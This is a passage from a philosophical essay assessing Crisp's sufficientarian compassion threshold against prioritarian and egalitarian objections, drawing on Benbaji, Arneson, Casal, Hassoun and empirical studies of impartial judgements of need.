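In his reply, Crisp wrote of resentment instead of envy, because the philosopher John Skorupski had persuaded him that envy can be reasonable and free of resentment. He also explained that he meant a more primitive sympathy, a "feeling along with" others that involves no judgement. Suppose you and I belong to a tribe of hunter-gatherers. You find many berries and I find none, so I am angry, though I would calm down if you dropped them all in a pond. That evening I feel the same anger because another member's child has found more food than my child has. The next day I feel it on behalf of a stranger who has done worse than another stranger, and at no stage have I asked whether my anger is reasonable.

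Cholewa (2024), in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, finds Crisp's hypothesis unconvincing and cites Temkin's point about sympathy, but the story of the tribe answers that point fairly well. A more serious weakness is that the tribe is only a story, and what Crisp says about real children is suggestive at best. He mentions that his two-year-old daughter and her friends were certainly envious, though he could discern no moral notions in them. John Rawls had said that children's social feeling could equally well come from a sense of being treated unfairly, which Crisp thinks could be true only of older children. Temkin's child with one piece of candy might be showing either envy or a sense of unfairness.

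The hypothesis may also discredit compassion, if a natural origin is enough to discredit fairness. Compassion presumably has humble origins too, perhaps in parents' concern for their young, and Crisp reshapes it to be impartial, just as his tribe's anger becomes impartial. Crisp could answer that compassionate people want things to go better for somebody, whereas the resentful people in his story would be satisfied if the berries fell in the pond. That difference is real, but the levelling-down objection already relies on it, so the story adds little for anyone unmoved by the stream case. Crisp claims only that his hypothesis casts some doubt on fairness and needs an answer.

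### Priority without a stopping point

Prioritarians can avoid this dispute. They would hide the first bill from Andrea because Becky is worse off. But they would see no reason to kick the second one into the stream, since this would deprive Andrea of a pleasure without benefiting Becky. Many people will have both reactions, and prioritarianism fits the two together better than Crisp's view or Temkin's does.

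In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea of sufficiency as "a privileged level of well-being" that separates the badly off from the well off. Prioritarians recognise no such level. They think priority shrinks as people become better off but never reaches zero, so they don't have to explain why it should end at one point and not one unit higher.

Defenders of this view have to explain why many people see no reason to prefer the person at 80 to the person at 90 in the Beverly Hills case. On Crisp's table, where the weights fall by one at every step, a benefit to the person at 80 counts for almost twice as much as the same benefit to the person at 90. But weights can also fall steeply at first and then level off. If a unit of welfare for someone at level *n* counted for 1 + 100/*n*, for example, it would count for 101 at level 1, 11 at level 10, 2.25 at level 80 and about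 2.11 at level 90. The person at 80 would still have priority, but only by about 7 per cent. People who feel indifferent about who gets the wine might not be able to tell such a slight priority from none.

This makes Crisp's other case harder for prioritarians. With these weights, relieving the pain of ten people at level 1 would be worth about 5,000, while handing out 15,000 chocolates would be worth about 30,000, a much wider margin than in Crisp's table. To favor relieving the pain, a prioritarian who used these weights would have to limit how much the number of people counts or give extra weight to large benefits.

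Temkin sees a further difficulty for prioritarians. When Crisp asks why Becky should come before Andrea, they can only answer that Becky is worse off, and Crisp denies that this matters at her level of well-being. Egalitarians can add that it is unfair for Becky to be worse off, but they have no further answer when Hausman asks what is bad about the unfairness.

Another objection targets the negative claim of sufficientarianism, which denies that equality or priority matters once people reach the threshold of having enough. Casal (2007) criticised this claim in *Why sufficiency is not enough*. Colin Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports her conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement but not replace principles of equality and priority. The criticism applies to Crisp, who wanted to replace them. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, cites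 him among the defenders of the negative claim and says that a view combining the negative and positive claims faces decisive objections when applied to people of the same generation.

Casal's later article also gives a reason to doubt any threshold measured in welfare, as Crisp's is. Needs have a natural end, because once a starving stranger has had enough food, more food brings no further nutritional benefit. Welfare has no such end, so a welfare threshold looks arbitrary, and Casal thinks a welfare scale fits better with equality, utility or priority. Crisp considered tying his threshold to needs but decided that compassion continues after people's needs are met, which leaves him only the spectator's compassion to set the threshold.

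### Beverly Hills in three settings

One could accept Casal's conclusion and still keep a compassion threshold, if some other principle applied above it. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes people who are indifferent to inequalities above a threshold from people who are merely agnostic about them. Crisp is indifferent, mainly because of the Beverly Hills case.

Temkin thinks an egalitarian could share Crisp's reaction to that case. One measure of inequality he discusses is everyone's total distance from the median. In the real world the rich and the super-rich are both far above the median, so giving two more units to a person in either group would increase inequality equally. Crisp replied that this doesn't hold in the world he had in mind, which contains only the 10,010 people in the example. The median there is 90, and the ten people at 80 are a total of 100 units away from it. Giving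 them the Lafite would reduce that total to 80, while giving the others the Latour would raise the median to 92 and the total to 120. Equality on this measure therefore favours the ten, and Crisp takes that as a reason to doubt egalitarianism.

Cholewa proposes considering three settings because the setting matters so much. In each, the giver can hand out the Lafite, the Latour or nothing, and nobody deserves to be better or worse off. The first is our own world, with some eight billion other people, many of them hungry. Temkin would rather nobody got the wine, even if the resources couldn't go to anyone in need, because he thinks more luxuries for the fortunate make an unfair world still more unfair. Cholewa finds this reaction compelling but expects others to want to give the Latour to the larger group, and he leaves the question open.

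In the second setting, the 10,010 people live together as one society and nobody else exists in their world. Crisp intended this setting and sees no reason to favour the ten, but Cholewa does. The ten, about 0.1 per cent of the society, are noticeably worse off than the rest through no fault of their own, and he thinks most of us would call that unjust. On his view, the ten therefore have some priority, although the much larger number of people who would enjoy the Latour might outweigh it.

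The third setting puts the ten and the 10,000 in separate, unconnected worlds, and the giver in yet another. Here Cholewa thinks it natural to give the Latour to the 10,000 simply because the total benefit is greater. He explains the change by saying fairness applies only between people one can reasonably compare. He would keep Crisp's threshold and add a second one that carries no absolute priority and moves with the welfare levels in a society.

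Cholewa's third verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups are very unequal in size. On Crisp's table the Latour is worth far more in total than the Lafite, so a prioritarian would also give the Latour to the 10,000, in both settings. A better test would have ten people in each group. Prioritarians would then favour the people at 80 whether or not the groups shared a world, and Crisp would favour neither group in either setting. Cholewa's view implies that the people at 80 would have priority only if they shared a society with the others.

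Those who agree with Cholewa about this smaller case have some reason to think that fairness, not priority, still matters above the threshold. But this fairness would be narrower than the kind some egalitarians believe in. They think inequality is bad even between two populations that have never heard of each other, as in Parfit's example. Casal notes that others regard equality as an ideal only for communities whose members depend on one another, and remarks that it seems odd to care whether individuals in another galaxy are better off than we are.

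## Whether the spectator's compassion sets the threshold or presupposes it

Most of the critics so far grant Crisp that compassion ends at some welfare level, and ask what might still matter above it. Arneson doubted that there was any such level. In a passage from 2000 that Benbaji quotes, he described a smooth continuum of levels at which people can flourish, and asked why the line should go at one of them rather than a little higher or lower. He could not see how to pick out any level as enough, "not even a broad thick line".

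Arneson complains that nothing on the welfare scale explains why a line, even a thick one, should be where it is. A sufficientarian therefore can't answer him by admitting that the threshold is vague. Baldness is vague too, since there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but we know what baldness is and why having no hair counts as bald.

Segall (2014), in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, separates the difficulty of drawing the line from the question of what value underlies it, and pursues only the question of value. But the two are connected, because if we knew why it matters that people have enough, we could look for the level at which that reason no longer applies. Crisp takes this approach, and the reason he gives is compassion.

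Arneson's doubt is more serious for views on which more changes at the threshold. On what Benbaji calls weak sufficientarianism, the extra weight for the worse off shrinks smoothly to zero at the threshold, so putting the threshold a few units too high or too low would cause only small mistakes. On Crisp's strong version, if the threshold is at 25, a nontrivial benefit to a person at 24 outranks any benefit to people at 90. Once she reaches 25, she has no priority over them, though the gap has only shrunk from 66 units to 65.

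Critics might describe one person living just above the threshold and another living in heavenly bliss, and ask whether the first has no priority over the second. Crisp answers that if readers want to help the first person, the threshold is too low and he can raise it. He thinks critics can refute him only by dealing with cases like Beverly Hills, where nobody seems to have priority. Benbaji accepts this answer from a weak sufficientarian but calls it a "two-edged sword" for Crisp. Each time Crisp raises the threshold, he gives absolute priority to people who are better off than those it covered before. Someone might be far enough from bliss to deserve a little extra weight without deserving to come before everyone above her. Crisp therefore needs the spectator's compassion to set the threshold, since he can't move it to suit each case.

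### The circularity argument

Benbaji argues that compassion can't do this, because of the way Crisp has reshaped it. His argument has five steps:

1. Crisp uses the spectator's compassion to find the level at which special claims to help end.
2. Ordinary compassion doesn't end at any such level, since a compassionate person will feel for someone with a headache even if her life is going very well.
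3. Crisp therefore counts the spectator's concern as compassion only where it follows just claims, and calls his concern for the well off benevolence.
4. Nobody can tell which concern follows just claims without already knowing which claims are just.
5. So the spectator's lack of compassion can't show that people above the threshold have no special claim.

A prioritarian can use the fourth step to describe a rival spectator. Suppose 101 is the highest welfare level anyone can reach, as in Crisp's table. The rival feels great compassion for people at 1 and much less for people at 80, and stops feeling it only at 101. If wine can go to either a person at 80 or a person at 90, Crisp's spectator has no preference, while the rival slightly prefers the person at 80. Crisp can't object that this stretches the word "compassion", because he has stretched it himself. He can reply that the rival's compassion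 no longer matches just claims once people are that well off, but this restates the sufficientarian view, which he was using the spectator to support.

Benbaji also thinks Crisp treats two intuitions unequally. Many people don't mind whether the rich or the super-rich get fine wine. Benbaji believes we also see a special reason to spare the super-rich pain, and that this can matter more than giving good chocolate to the badly off. In the wine case, Crisp argues that there is no special claim because there is no compassion, yet in the pain case he has to say that compassion there doesn't correspond to a just claim. Crisp may be right about both cases, but to tell them apart he needs an independent way to identify just claims, which would leave little need for the spectator.

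The same difficulty affects Crisp's defence of absolute priority. He concedes that it can seem implausible to put a small benefit to the badly off before a huge benefit to others, but suggests it will seem less so once we recognise that compassion no longer applies above the threshold. This would give his view some support if we had established where compassion ends without relying on judgments about what is just. But if compassion by definition follows just claims, readers who doubt that absolute priority is just have no new reason to accept it.

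Benbaji's argument combines two changes that Crisp made to ordinary compassion. Crisp first set the headache aside on the ground that theorized compassion gives special weight to the badly off. Later, when answering Temkin about John, whose own choices might weaken his claim to help, he spoke of compassion following just claims. He could drop this second change and let the spectator feel the same compassion for John whatever caused his misery. That would remove only part of the circularity, because "badly off" would still need a meaning that doesn't come from the threshold. Crisp says that a being has enough when it can live a sufficiently good life, but Arneson asks what counts as sufficient.

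### Two ways out of the circle

Crisp can reply that he offered the spectator as a heuristic, not a proof, so it only has to help us think. When we imagine being in each person's position in turn, we may notice things we would miss in a table of numbers. Someone might discover that she cares far more about a rise from 10 to 20 than about a rise from 80 to 90. Using the spectator this way isn't circular, because it only helps her find out what she already believes.

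Imagining the spectator works well as long as people who try it get the same result. But if you find no special concern left at 80 and a prioritarian finds a little, imagining the spectator again won't settle the matter. Even if everyone's concern stopped at about 60, Arneson could still ask why this marked the end of people's claims and not merely the limit of what we can feel.

Crisp could also start from compassion as people actually feel it, and correct only the faults we can identify without mentioning a threshold. For example, an impartial judge shouldn't favour friends or give more weight to suffering they happen to see. If the corrected compassion still ended at some welfare level, that would be evidence for a threshold, and a prioritarian couldn't match it just by describing a different spectator.

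However, ordinary compassion doesn't seem to follow welfare levels very closely. We feel it for a woman at a welfare level of 95 whose child has just died, and may feel little for a man at level 30 who has got used to his life and never complains. It responds mostly to suffering and loss. Crisp partly allows for this by counting present suffering alongside the quality of a whole life. But the more weight he gives to present suffering, the less his threshold looks like a level that people can pass for good.

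### What compassion responds to

Some philosophical accounts of compassion give it a clearer stopping point than others. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum analyses compassion in terms of judgements. A person who feels it judges that someone has suffered a serious misfortune that they didn't fully deserve, and sees that person's good as important to her own goals. Compassion then stops where misfortune is no longer serious, as when someone mislays an umbrella. The judgement about desert would also explain why a spectator might feel less for John if he had chosen badly.

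This account gives Crisp a stopping point, but compassion doesn't set it, because anyone who feels compassion has already judged the misfortune serious by some standard. That standard also applies to misfortunes, which can happen to people at any welfare level, so it would exclude the mislaid umbrella but include the woman at welfare level 95 who has lost her child.

In *Compassion and Beyond* (2008), Crisp rejected Nussbaum's account and argued that compassion is a feeling. On his broadly Aristotelian view of the virtue, a virtuous person has this feeling when, and as much as, she should. A feeling could be better evidence than a judgement, because it need not already contain a verdict about who is badly off. But feelings come in degrees, and nothing about distress at other people's troubles makes it stop at one level of welfare. The virtue would have to supply any definite threshold, and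 then we need to know for whom a virtuous person should feel compassion.

In *Impartiality, Compassion, and Modal Imagination*, Piper (1991) argues that compassion itself requires impartiality. She is replying to Lawrence Blum's complaint that moral theories which give impartiality a major role leave too little room for compassion. On her analysis, a compassionate person imagines another's inner life, feels empathy and sympathy, is disposed to help, and is strictly impartial. If this is right, Crisp's spectator is less artificial than it first appears, because impartiality is already part of compassion.

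But Piper also explains why impartiality can't set a threshold. Judging impartially means applying a standard by considering only the features it concerns. An employer who wants the most competent candidate but looks only among members of her own club is biased, and we can say so only because we know that competence was the standard. On Piper's view, compassion disposes people to help the needy, and the question is who counts as needy. One spectator might set the threshold at 25 and another at 101, and both could apply their own standard impartially.

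Piper then describes a primitive kind of self-centredness, in which people think an event is significant because it moves them. We ordinarily suppose instead that an event moves us because it is significant, and a virtuous spectator should surely be like us in this. The spectator would then stop feeling compassion for people because they had enough, and the end of the compassion would not be what made it enough. The spectator's feelings could still be a good guide to whether people have enough, just as an experienced doctor's worry is a guide to how ill a patient is even though the illness explains the worry.

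### Thresholds that do not depend on compassion

Benbaji is a sufficientarian himself. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), he denied that the worse off of two people always has at least some priority, and argued for a single level of having enough. A year later he argued that there are at least three thresholds.

He also tries to explain why thresholds look arbitrary to philosophers. On a numerical scale, each step looks like every other. But a person may have a special claim because her life is no longer worth living, or because she is in pain, and we lose sight of these facts when we replace them with numbers. If he is right, Arneson should have looked for the threshold in the lives themselves, which can differ sharply even when the scale of welfare is smooth.

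Benbaji's lowest threshold is personhood. The mental capacities that make someone a person come in degrees, but he thinks being a person is all or nothing. He also thinks someone who ceased to be a person would no longer have a life worth living. He places the boundary at −30 and imagines X just above it and Y at −25. We can either keep X from falling to −31 or raise Y to −20. Y would gain five units, yet Benbaji expects most of us to help X. He thinks this priority would disappear if X were in no danger of losing personhood.

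The claim that X stands to lose only one unit is hard to believe, because ceasing to be a person and being left with a life not worth living sounds like an enormous loss. The size of that loss could explain our choice without any threshold. Benbaji replies that welfare and these capacities decline together, so a small loss of capacity is usually a small loss of welfare. But he concedes in a note that the boundary of personhood is very blurred in reality and that the fall across it might be relatively big.

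The pain threshold applies to moments, not whole lives. Suppose a pill could either spare X a painful hour, raising its value to her from −1 to 0, or give Y an hour of great pleasure worth 10. Benbaji would give X the pill. If the choice were instead between Y and a third person, Z, who could go from 0 to 1, he would see no such reason to favour Z, although Z would gain as much as X. A utilitarian might say that anyone who agrees has assigned X's pain too small a number. Benbaji answers that pain and pleasure lie on a continuous scale, and that it is more natural to say that a unit of pain counts for more. He recognises a harder case, in which X and Y would both prefer that Y pay X to bear the pain. It seems wrong to insist on relieving X in that case.

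The luxury threshold comes from the Beverly Hills case. People above it are so well off at the time that any small benefit to them would be a luxury, such as another holiday. On Benbaji's view, a benefit matters more when more of these thresholds lie above the recipient, but differences in welfare between two neighbouring thresholds don't matter at all. A person who is barely free of pain therefore has no priority over someone just short of luxury, which is a strange result. Crisp's view avoids this result if both people are below his threshold, because he gives more weight to the worse off there.

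Arneson could ask the same question about the luxury threshold, which rests mainly on our reaction to Beverly Hills. Benbaji's case is strongest for pain, because people can tell pain from its absence without a theory of distribution. Ordinary compassion is also surest about pain. But a pain threshold is too low for Crisp, since people can be free of pain and still have lives that are far from good enough.

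Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, suggest instead that people lack enough when they are under duress. This too defines the threshold without relying on compassion, though duress also comes in degrees.

In *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, Hassoun (2021) thinks that earlier theories lack a plausible, independent account of the threshold, and proposes finding it by having reasonable, free and caring people imagine living another person's life, with that person's history, character and circumstances. The life is minimally good if they would be content to live it. Because they must be content to bear its burdens themselves, they can't set a standard for others that they would refuse for themselves.

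Hassoun's question is better than Crisp's in one respect, since I can ask whether I would be content with a certain life before deciding who has a just claim to what. The word "reasonable" brings back some of the difficulty, because the procedure has to exclude people who would be content with almost nothing and people whom no amount would satisfy. But Hassoun thinks that reasonable people judge a life minimally good because it is, not the other way round, and that they can be mistaken. When they disagree, they should try to resolve it through discussion.

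Even if the procedure works, it establishes less than Crisp needs. Hassoun is looking for a basic minimum and leaves open whether justice requires more. I might be content to live a certain life and still think it unfair that others who are no more deserving live much better ones. The procedure could identify the level below which people have an especially strong claim, but it could not show that they have no priority above that level.

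### Where impartial people draw the line

Researchers can approximate an ideal spectator by asking people to judge cases in which they have nothing to gain or lose. Konow (2006) calls such people quasi-spectators in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* In his surveys, one group read a short description of a case and another read the same description with more detail. One case was about how far a pulp mill should reduce its pollution, and the second group learned more about what this would mean for the workers and neighbours. The extra information changed people's views and brought them closer together. Konow takes this convergence as a sign that their views were approaching those of a fully informed, impartial spectator.

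Crisp could use this idea, because if people agreed more about where compassion ends as they learned more about the lives in question, it would be harder to say that he had simply set the threshold by definition. But Konow assumes that spectators share a set of values, so their agreement might show what those values imply without showing that they are correct.

*Needs as reference points* (Weiss, Bauer and Traub, 2017) tested whether impartial people treat a level of need as special. The 116 participants, mostly students in Hamburg, read about a new village where the regional parliament could build up to 2,000 units of living space for each household. One group learned that the residents had agreed on 1,000 units as the minimum for a decent life, and that this would be cramped and barely enough. The other group learned nothing about needs. Participants rated how just it would be to give every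 household nothing, 200 units, 400 units and so on up to 2,000.

In the group that knew the minimum, the average rating rose from about 27 per cent at 800 units to about 70 per cent at 1,000, then more slowly above that. When participants compared neighbouring amounts directly, they again saw the biggest difference between 800 and 1,000. In the other group, the ratings rose in almost a straight line.

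The rise above 1,000 units is no evidence against Crisp's view. His spectator also wants people above the threshold to do better, and every household got the same amount, so nobody had to choose between the worse off and the better off. The jump at 1,000 gives his view little support, because the researchers had told that group of participants where the minimum was. The group that wasn't told saw something more like Arneson's smooth continuum. Both groups associated 1,000 units with about the same real size, a median of 25 square metres per person, although only one had heard that it would be cramped. People readily use a threshold when they are given one, but there is little evidence here that they would have found it themselves.

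Weiss and colleagues think the minimum served as a reference point, much as people judge gains and losses by where they started. They worry that this distorts judgement, since participants who knew the minimum saw little improvement between nothing and 600 units, where a household with no home would surely see a large one. Participants who knew the minimum also agreed more than the other group about amounts up to 600 units, but less about 2,000 units. The greater disagreement at 2,000 units gives some reason to doubt that informed spectators will converge on what justice requires when people have plenty.

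The averages also hide differences between participants. Only three, about 6 per cent of the group that knew the minimum, rated everything below it 0 and everything at or above it 100. In *Needs and justice*, a University of Oldenburg interview about a study of the same design, Bauer said that many different ideas of justice lay behind the overall pattern. People also seem to distinguish between kinds of need. In a summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Bauer writes that impartial people consider needs for survival the most important, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy. Several thresholds would fit this ranking better than one.

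A second experiment by Weiss and colleagues is more relevant to Crisp's question. Another 117 people judged ways of dividing living space among four households, which could now get different amounts. When all four were below the minimum, participants generally preferred the more equal division, though they found inequality less unjust if they knew about the minimum. When all four were above it, knowing about the minimum made no significant difference to how unjust they found inequality. If they had thought fairness stops mattering once everyone has enough, learning that everyone had enough should have weakened any objection to the inequality. Crisp could reply that a cramped home is well below his threshold, so these households might not have had enough in his sense.

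Groups come closer to his principle in experiments where they choose rules for distributing income before anyone knows what their own income will be. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran influential experiments of this kind. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) report that the most popular choice in paid laboratory experiments is to guarantee a minimum and otherwise maximize average income. This resembles Crisp's priority for the badly off combined with utilitarianism above the threshold. But these participants had a stake in the result, and a guaranteed minimum protects anyone who might end up at the bottom. Konow doubts that people in such experiments leave their own interests "at the laboratory door".

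Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026), in *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, tried to separate concern for basic needs from other motives. In five experiments in Germany and Georgia, 446 participants chose among ways to divide money between themselves and four other people. They knew how much money a person needed to meet basic needs, and the choices set meeting those needs against other aims, such as doing as much as possible for whoever had least. In the five basic choices, 34 per cent of participants made at least one choice that fitted a concern for basic needs, and 9 per cent did so consistently. Some gave up part of their own income to do so.

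Participants who could lose money were not impartial spectators, and more of them might have favoured meeting needs if it had cost them nothing. The experiments are still good evidence that some people care about others reaching a certain level, not just about helping the worst off. Dohmen and colleagues also found that participants tended to care more about reducing the total shortfall than about how many people fell short. But the researchers told participants where the threshold was, so this study can't show that impartial concern would lead people to one either.

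### Compassion for one and for many

Ordinary compassion also fades for reasons unrelated to how well off people are. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people felt most for a single child in need, and that compassion could begin to decline with the second. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested that people hold back their feelings when the needs of a large group threaten to overwhelm them. In their first experiment, participants felt less compassion for a group than for one person only when they expected to be asked for money.

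An impartial spectator has no money to protect and would not become overwhelmed. We can therefore correct this fading of compassion without saying anything about a threshold, just as we can correct the tendency to favour friends. Crisp's principle already makes this correction below the threshold, where benefits matter more the more people receive them.

But compassion also tends to fade as people become better off, and a prioritarian can ask why we should trust it there. We know it goes wrong with the second child because we believe, apart from what we feel, that she matters as much as the first. To know it goes right with a person at 80, we would need an equally firm belief that this person has no stronger claim than someone at 90. Crisp believes this about people in Beverly Hills. A prioritarian who doesn't has no reason to see the spectator's loss of compassion as more than another failure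 of feeling.

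## Whether those below the threshold come first at any cost

Suppose the compassion threshold is 25, one person is at 22, and everyone else is at 26. You can either raise her to 24 or leave her at 22 and raise all the others to 100. Crisp assumes that two units are a nontrivial benefit, so under his Compassion Principle her gain of two units takes priority over a gain of 74 units for each of the others, however many others there are.

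Crisp invented this case as a problem for his own view. He replies that compassion ends at the threshold, so there is a special reason to help the person at 22 that does not apply to helping the people at 26.

The circularity argument casts doubt on this reply, but the reply falls short even if compassion does end at 25. A special reason to help someone may still be weaker than other reasons. A doctor has a special reason to treat her own patients, but she should leave one with a sprained wrist to help the victims of a train crash. Crisp gives grounds to think that the spectator feels compassion for the person at 22 as well as benevolence towards everyone. To establish absolute priority, he must also show that the smallest nontrivial demand of compassion outweighs the largest demand of benevolence.

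His principle is milder than the rule he had rejected, of always helping whoever is worst off, because it favours everyone below the threshold and makes an exception for trivial benefits. But it may not seem much milder to people at 26 whose lives could improve enormously.

### A ranking in two steps

Susumu Cato calls absolute priority "the very heart of sufficientarianism". Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, build it into a formal ranking, which they present as partly a formal version of Crisp's proposal. For outcomes that contain the same people, a simple form of it has two steps:

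1. Add up how far people below the threshold fall short of it, giving more weight to the lower parts of the scale. The outcome with the smaller total is better.
2. If the totals are equal, the outcome with more total welfare above the threshold is better.

Let θ be the threshold, u a person's welfare level, and g(u) a value that rises more and more slowly as u increases. In step 1, each person below θ adds g(θ) − g(u) to the shortfall. In step 2, each person at or above θ adds u − θ to the surplus.

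The weights in Crisp's table can replace g. The steps from 22 to 25 have weights of 79, 78 and 77, which add up to a weighted shortfall of 234 for a person at 22.

| Outcome | The one person | Each of the others | Weighted shortfall | Surplus for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 22 | 26 | 234 | 1 |
| Help the one person | 24 | 26 | 77 | 1 |
| Help the others | 22 | 100 | 234 | 75 |

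Helping the one person wins at step 1, because a shortfall of 77 is smaller than one of 234. The surplus in the last column, however large, would matter only if the shortfalls were equal.

Bossert and colleagues make no exemption for trivial benefits, and they also allow some extra weight for the worse off among people above the threshold. To compare outcomes with different numbers of people, they use a critical level, the welfare level at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. They prove that a constant critical level can't be below the threshold if people below the threshold have absolute priority and if an outcome is always better when someone gains and nobody loses.

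Suppose the threshold is 25 and the critical level is 20. Adding a person at 22 would then be an improvement among people below the threshold, and absolute priority would make it outweigh any change above the threshold. The outcome would therefore be better if she lived at 22 than if she lived at 30, even though she would be better off at 30 and nobody else would be worse off.

The critical level must therefore be 25 or higher. *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert 2021) studies the simpler case in which it equals the threshold. Either way, adding a person at 24 makes the outcome worse, even if her life is well worth living and her birth greatly benefits everyone above the threshold. Adding one person whose life is worse than nothing can even be better than adding many people at 24. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and Bossert and colleagues can avoid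 it only by lowering the threshold to the level of a life no better than one without experiences. Crisp's cases keep the same people, so he could refuse to extend his principle to new lives, but he would then need another rule for them.

### Chocolates, a chapel and a dog

Crisp objected that prioritarians might give chocolates to the well off and leave others in pain. Benbaji reverses the example in a case he calls Chocolate to the Badly Off. We can give some good chocolate to a few people below the threshold, or a benefit of any size to any number of people above it. If the chocolate is good enough to count as a nontrivial benefit, absolute priority requires us to give it to those below the threshold.

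Benbaji thinks we can explain our reactions to both cases without absolute priority. Pain relief does far more for each person than a chocolate does, which is partly why it should come first when the people in pain are badly off. A chocolate is a small benefit even to someone who is badly off. On his view, the size of a benefit matters no matter who gets it, and it matters more than the number of people who benefit.

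In Benbaji's Michelangelo case, a supply of very good chocolates could go to a large group of badly off people, one each, and give each of them a tiny but nontrivial pleasure. Or it could all go to a great artist whose life is already very good. For some reason the chocolates would bring him to perfection, and he would paint something like the Sistine Chapel. He would gain less welfare than the others combined. Benbaji thinks it obvious that the artist's gain might still come first, which absolute priority rules out.

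The chapel makes this a poor test, because millions of people might enjoy the ceiling, including some who are badly off. If nobody but the artist ever saw it, many readers would probably be less sure that he should have the chocolate. Some philosophers told Benbaji that any reason to favour the artist was based on utility or perfection, not justice. He answers that sufficientarianism and prioritarianism are themselves ways of weighting utility, so their supporters can't neatly separate justice from utility.

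Benbaji's principle also has awkward results. It implies that a sum of welfare is worth more when one person gets it all than when two people share it. Benbaji accepts this but says that impartiality usually requires an equal division when there is no good reason to favour either person. Free trade is another test, since it brings small gains to many consumers and large losses to a few producers. Benbaji doesn't conclude that governments should ban it. He says that a very large number of small gains can outweigh a few large losses, and that we tend to compensate people who lose their jobs because their losses weigh so heavily.

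Crisp describes a stranger case. A thousand humans are in considerable pain, with welfare at 6, and a contented dog is at 3. You can either relieve the humans' pain, raising them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits, raising it to 4. If the threshold is 5 and the dog's gain is nontrivial, the biscuits come first. We feel compassion for the humans and not for the dog, but Crisp suspects that an impartial spectator might feel compassion in proportion to welfare, whatever the species. He is prepared to take this result seriously. He also mentions that it could be avoided by measuring how well a being is doing against the lives its own capacities allow, though he thinks this may be unnecessary.

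Benbaji doesn't think that bias in favour of our own species explains why we would help the humans, who would each gain fourteen units while the dog would gain one. Benbaji's view seems right, even if we accept that the dog has the lower welfare level. Someone who felt sorrier for the dog could still think that the humans' pain mattered more.

### Large benefits and large numbers

In another of Benbaji's cases, One Pleasant Day to the Sick, 100,000 young people have a deadly disease. One medicine would let a single patient live a normal life, while the other 99,999 would die in two days. Another medicine, at the same cost, would give all 100,000 one very pleasant day. Those days add up to about 274 years, and Benbaji stipulates that they are the greater total benefit. He thinks Crisp would have to choose the pleasant day, and he finds this implausible.

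Absolute priority doesn't affect this case, because all the patients are below the threshold. The case is an objection to adding up small benefits, and Crisp's example of the tortured prisoner and the migraines raises the same objection. With the weights in his table, enough cures outweigh the prisoner's release. Other weights wouldn't change this in the ranking of Bossert and colleagues, which adds up shortfalls. Releasing the prisoner removes a limited amount and each cure removes some, so enough cures will always add up to more.

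Crisp's remedy was to give more weight to the size of the benefit. Suppose a benefit counts for the cube of its size, leaving aside how badly off people are. Releasing the prisoner, a gain of 19 units, then counts for 6,859, and each migraine cure counts for 1. The prisoner comes before the several thousand people with migraines that Crisp imagines, but not before seven thousand. To put her first however many people have migraines, he would have to limit how much small benefits can add up to.

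He could do that, but it would make his treatment of the people at 26 harder to defend. Below the threshold, a gain of 19 units would be so important that no number of one-unit gains could outweigh it. Yet a gain of 74 units for people just above the threshold would have no weight against a gain of two units below it. A spectator who cares that much about the size of a benefit has no obvious reason to stop caring about it at 25.

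### Where the threshold could go

Benbaji's dilemma is that if a threshold is high enough to justify indifference to people above it, it is too high to justify giving absolute priority to people below it. The dilemma is easier to judge with numbers.

If the threshold is 25, a person at 26 has no more claim to a unit of welfare than a person at 100. Many people will find this hard to accept, since a life at 26 might contain a good deal of hardship. Crisp can answer by raising the threshold to 80, where the people in his Beverly Hills case are. It is much easier to believe that a person at 80 has no more claim than a person at 90. But a person at 78 then has absolute priority over everyone at 80 or above. Raising her to 80 would come before raising a million people from 81 to 101, the top of Crisp's scale, even though she is almost as well off as the people in Beverly Hills, whose claims to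 fine wine nobody considers urgent.

A compromise threshold leaves Crisp with both problems, though each is a little less troubling than at the extremes. If the threshold is 50, a person at 51 has no priority over a person at 100, and a person at 48 who could gain two units comes before any number of people at 51 who could each gain fifty.

He could use two thresholds instead, a low one for absolute priority and a high one above which nobody has priority. Compassion could then set only the high one, since he says compassion ends there, and he would need something else to set the low one. Severe suffering might do, but then the suffering would justify absolute priority, not the fact that the spectator feels compassion at all.

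The formal literature offers little help in choosing the threshold. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) reports that almost all formal versions of the view start from a threshold that someone has already chosen. It mentions Timmer's suggestion that the threshold could be chosen through fair democratic procedures. That might suit a government drawing a poverty line, but it would not help Crisp, because voters might set the threshold at a level where the spectator still felt compassion.

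### Using up every resource

Absolute priority may also be ruinously expensive. Some people are so ill that no amount of care will bring them up to the threshold, but more care will nearly always do them some nontrivial good. As long as it does, their care comes before schools, parks and concerts for people above the threshold. A society might never be able to spend on anything else, and a higher threshold would give more people the same priority.

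Christopher Freiman thinks a revised sufficientarianism can meet the most prominent challenges to the view. In *Why Poverty Matters Most* (2012), he defends the ideal that our main moral concern should be helping people who are badly off, whether or not others are better off. He argues that sufficientarianism expresses this ideal better than egalitarianism or prioritarianism does. A main concern can leave room for other concerns. On this reading, the ideal does not require absolute priority for the badly off, and a society that accepted it could spend heavily on the very ill and still pay for parks.

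A defender of absolute priority could point out that spending everything on care now would leave less for care later. A society that closed its schools and laboratories would soon have fewer doctors and medicines, so people below the threshold benefit from much of what is spent on others. This argument is stronger for schools than for concerts. It also implies that educating people above the threshold is worth paying for only because of what it does for people below, except when the choice makes no difference to anyone below.

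### Letting priority fade

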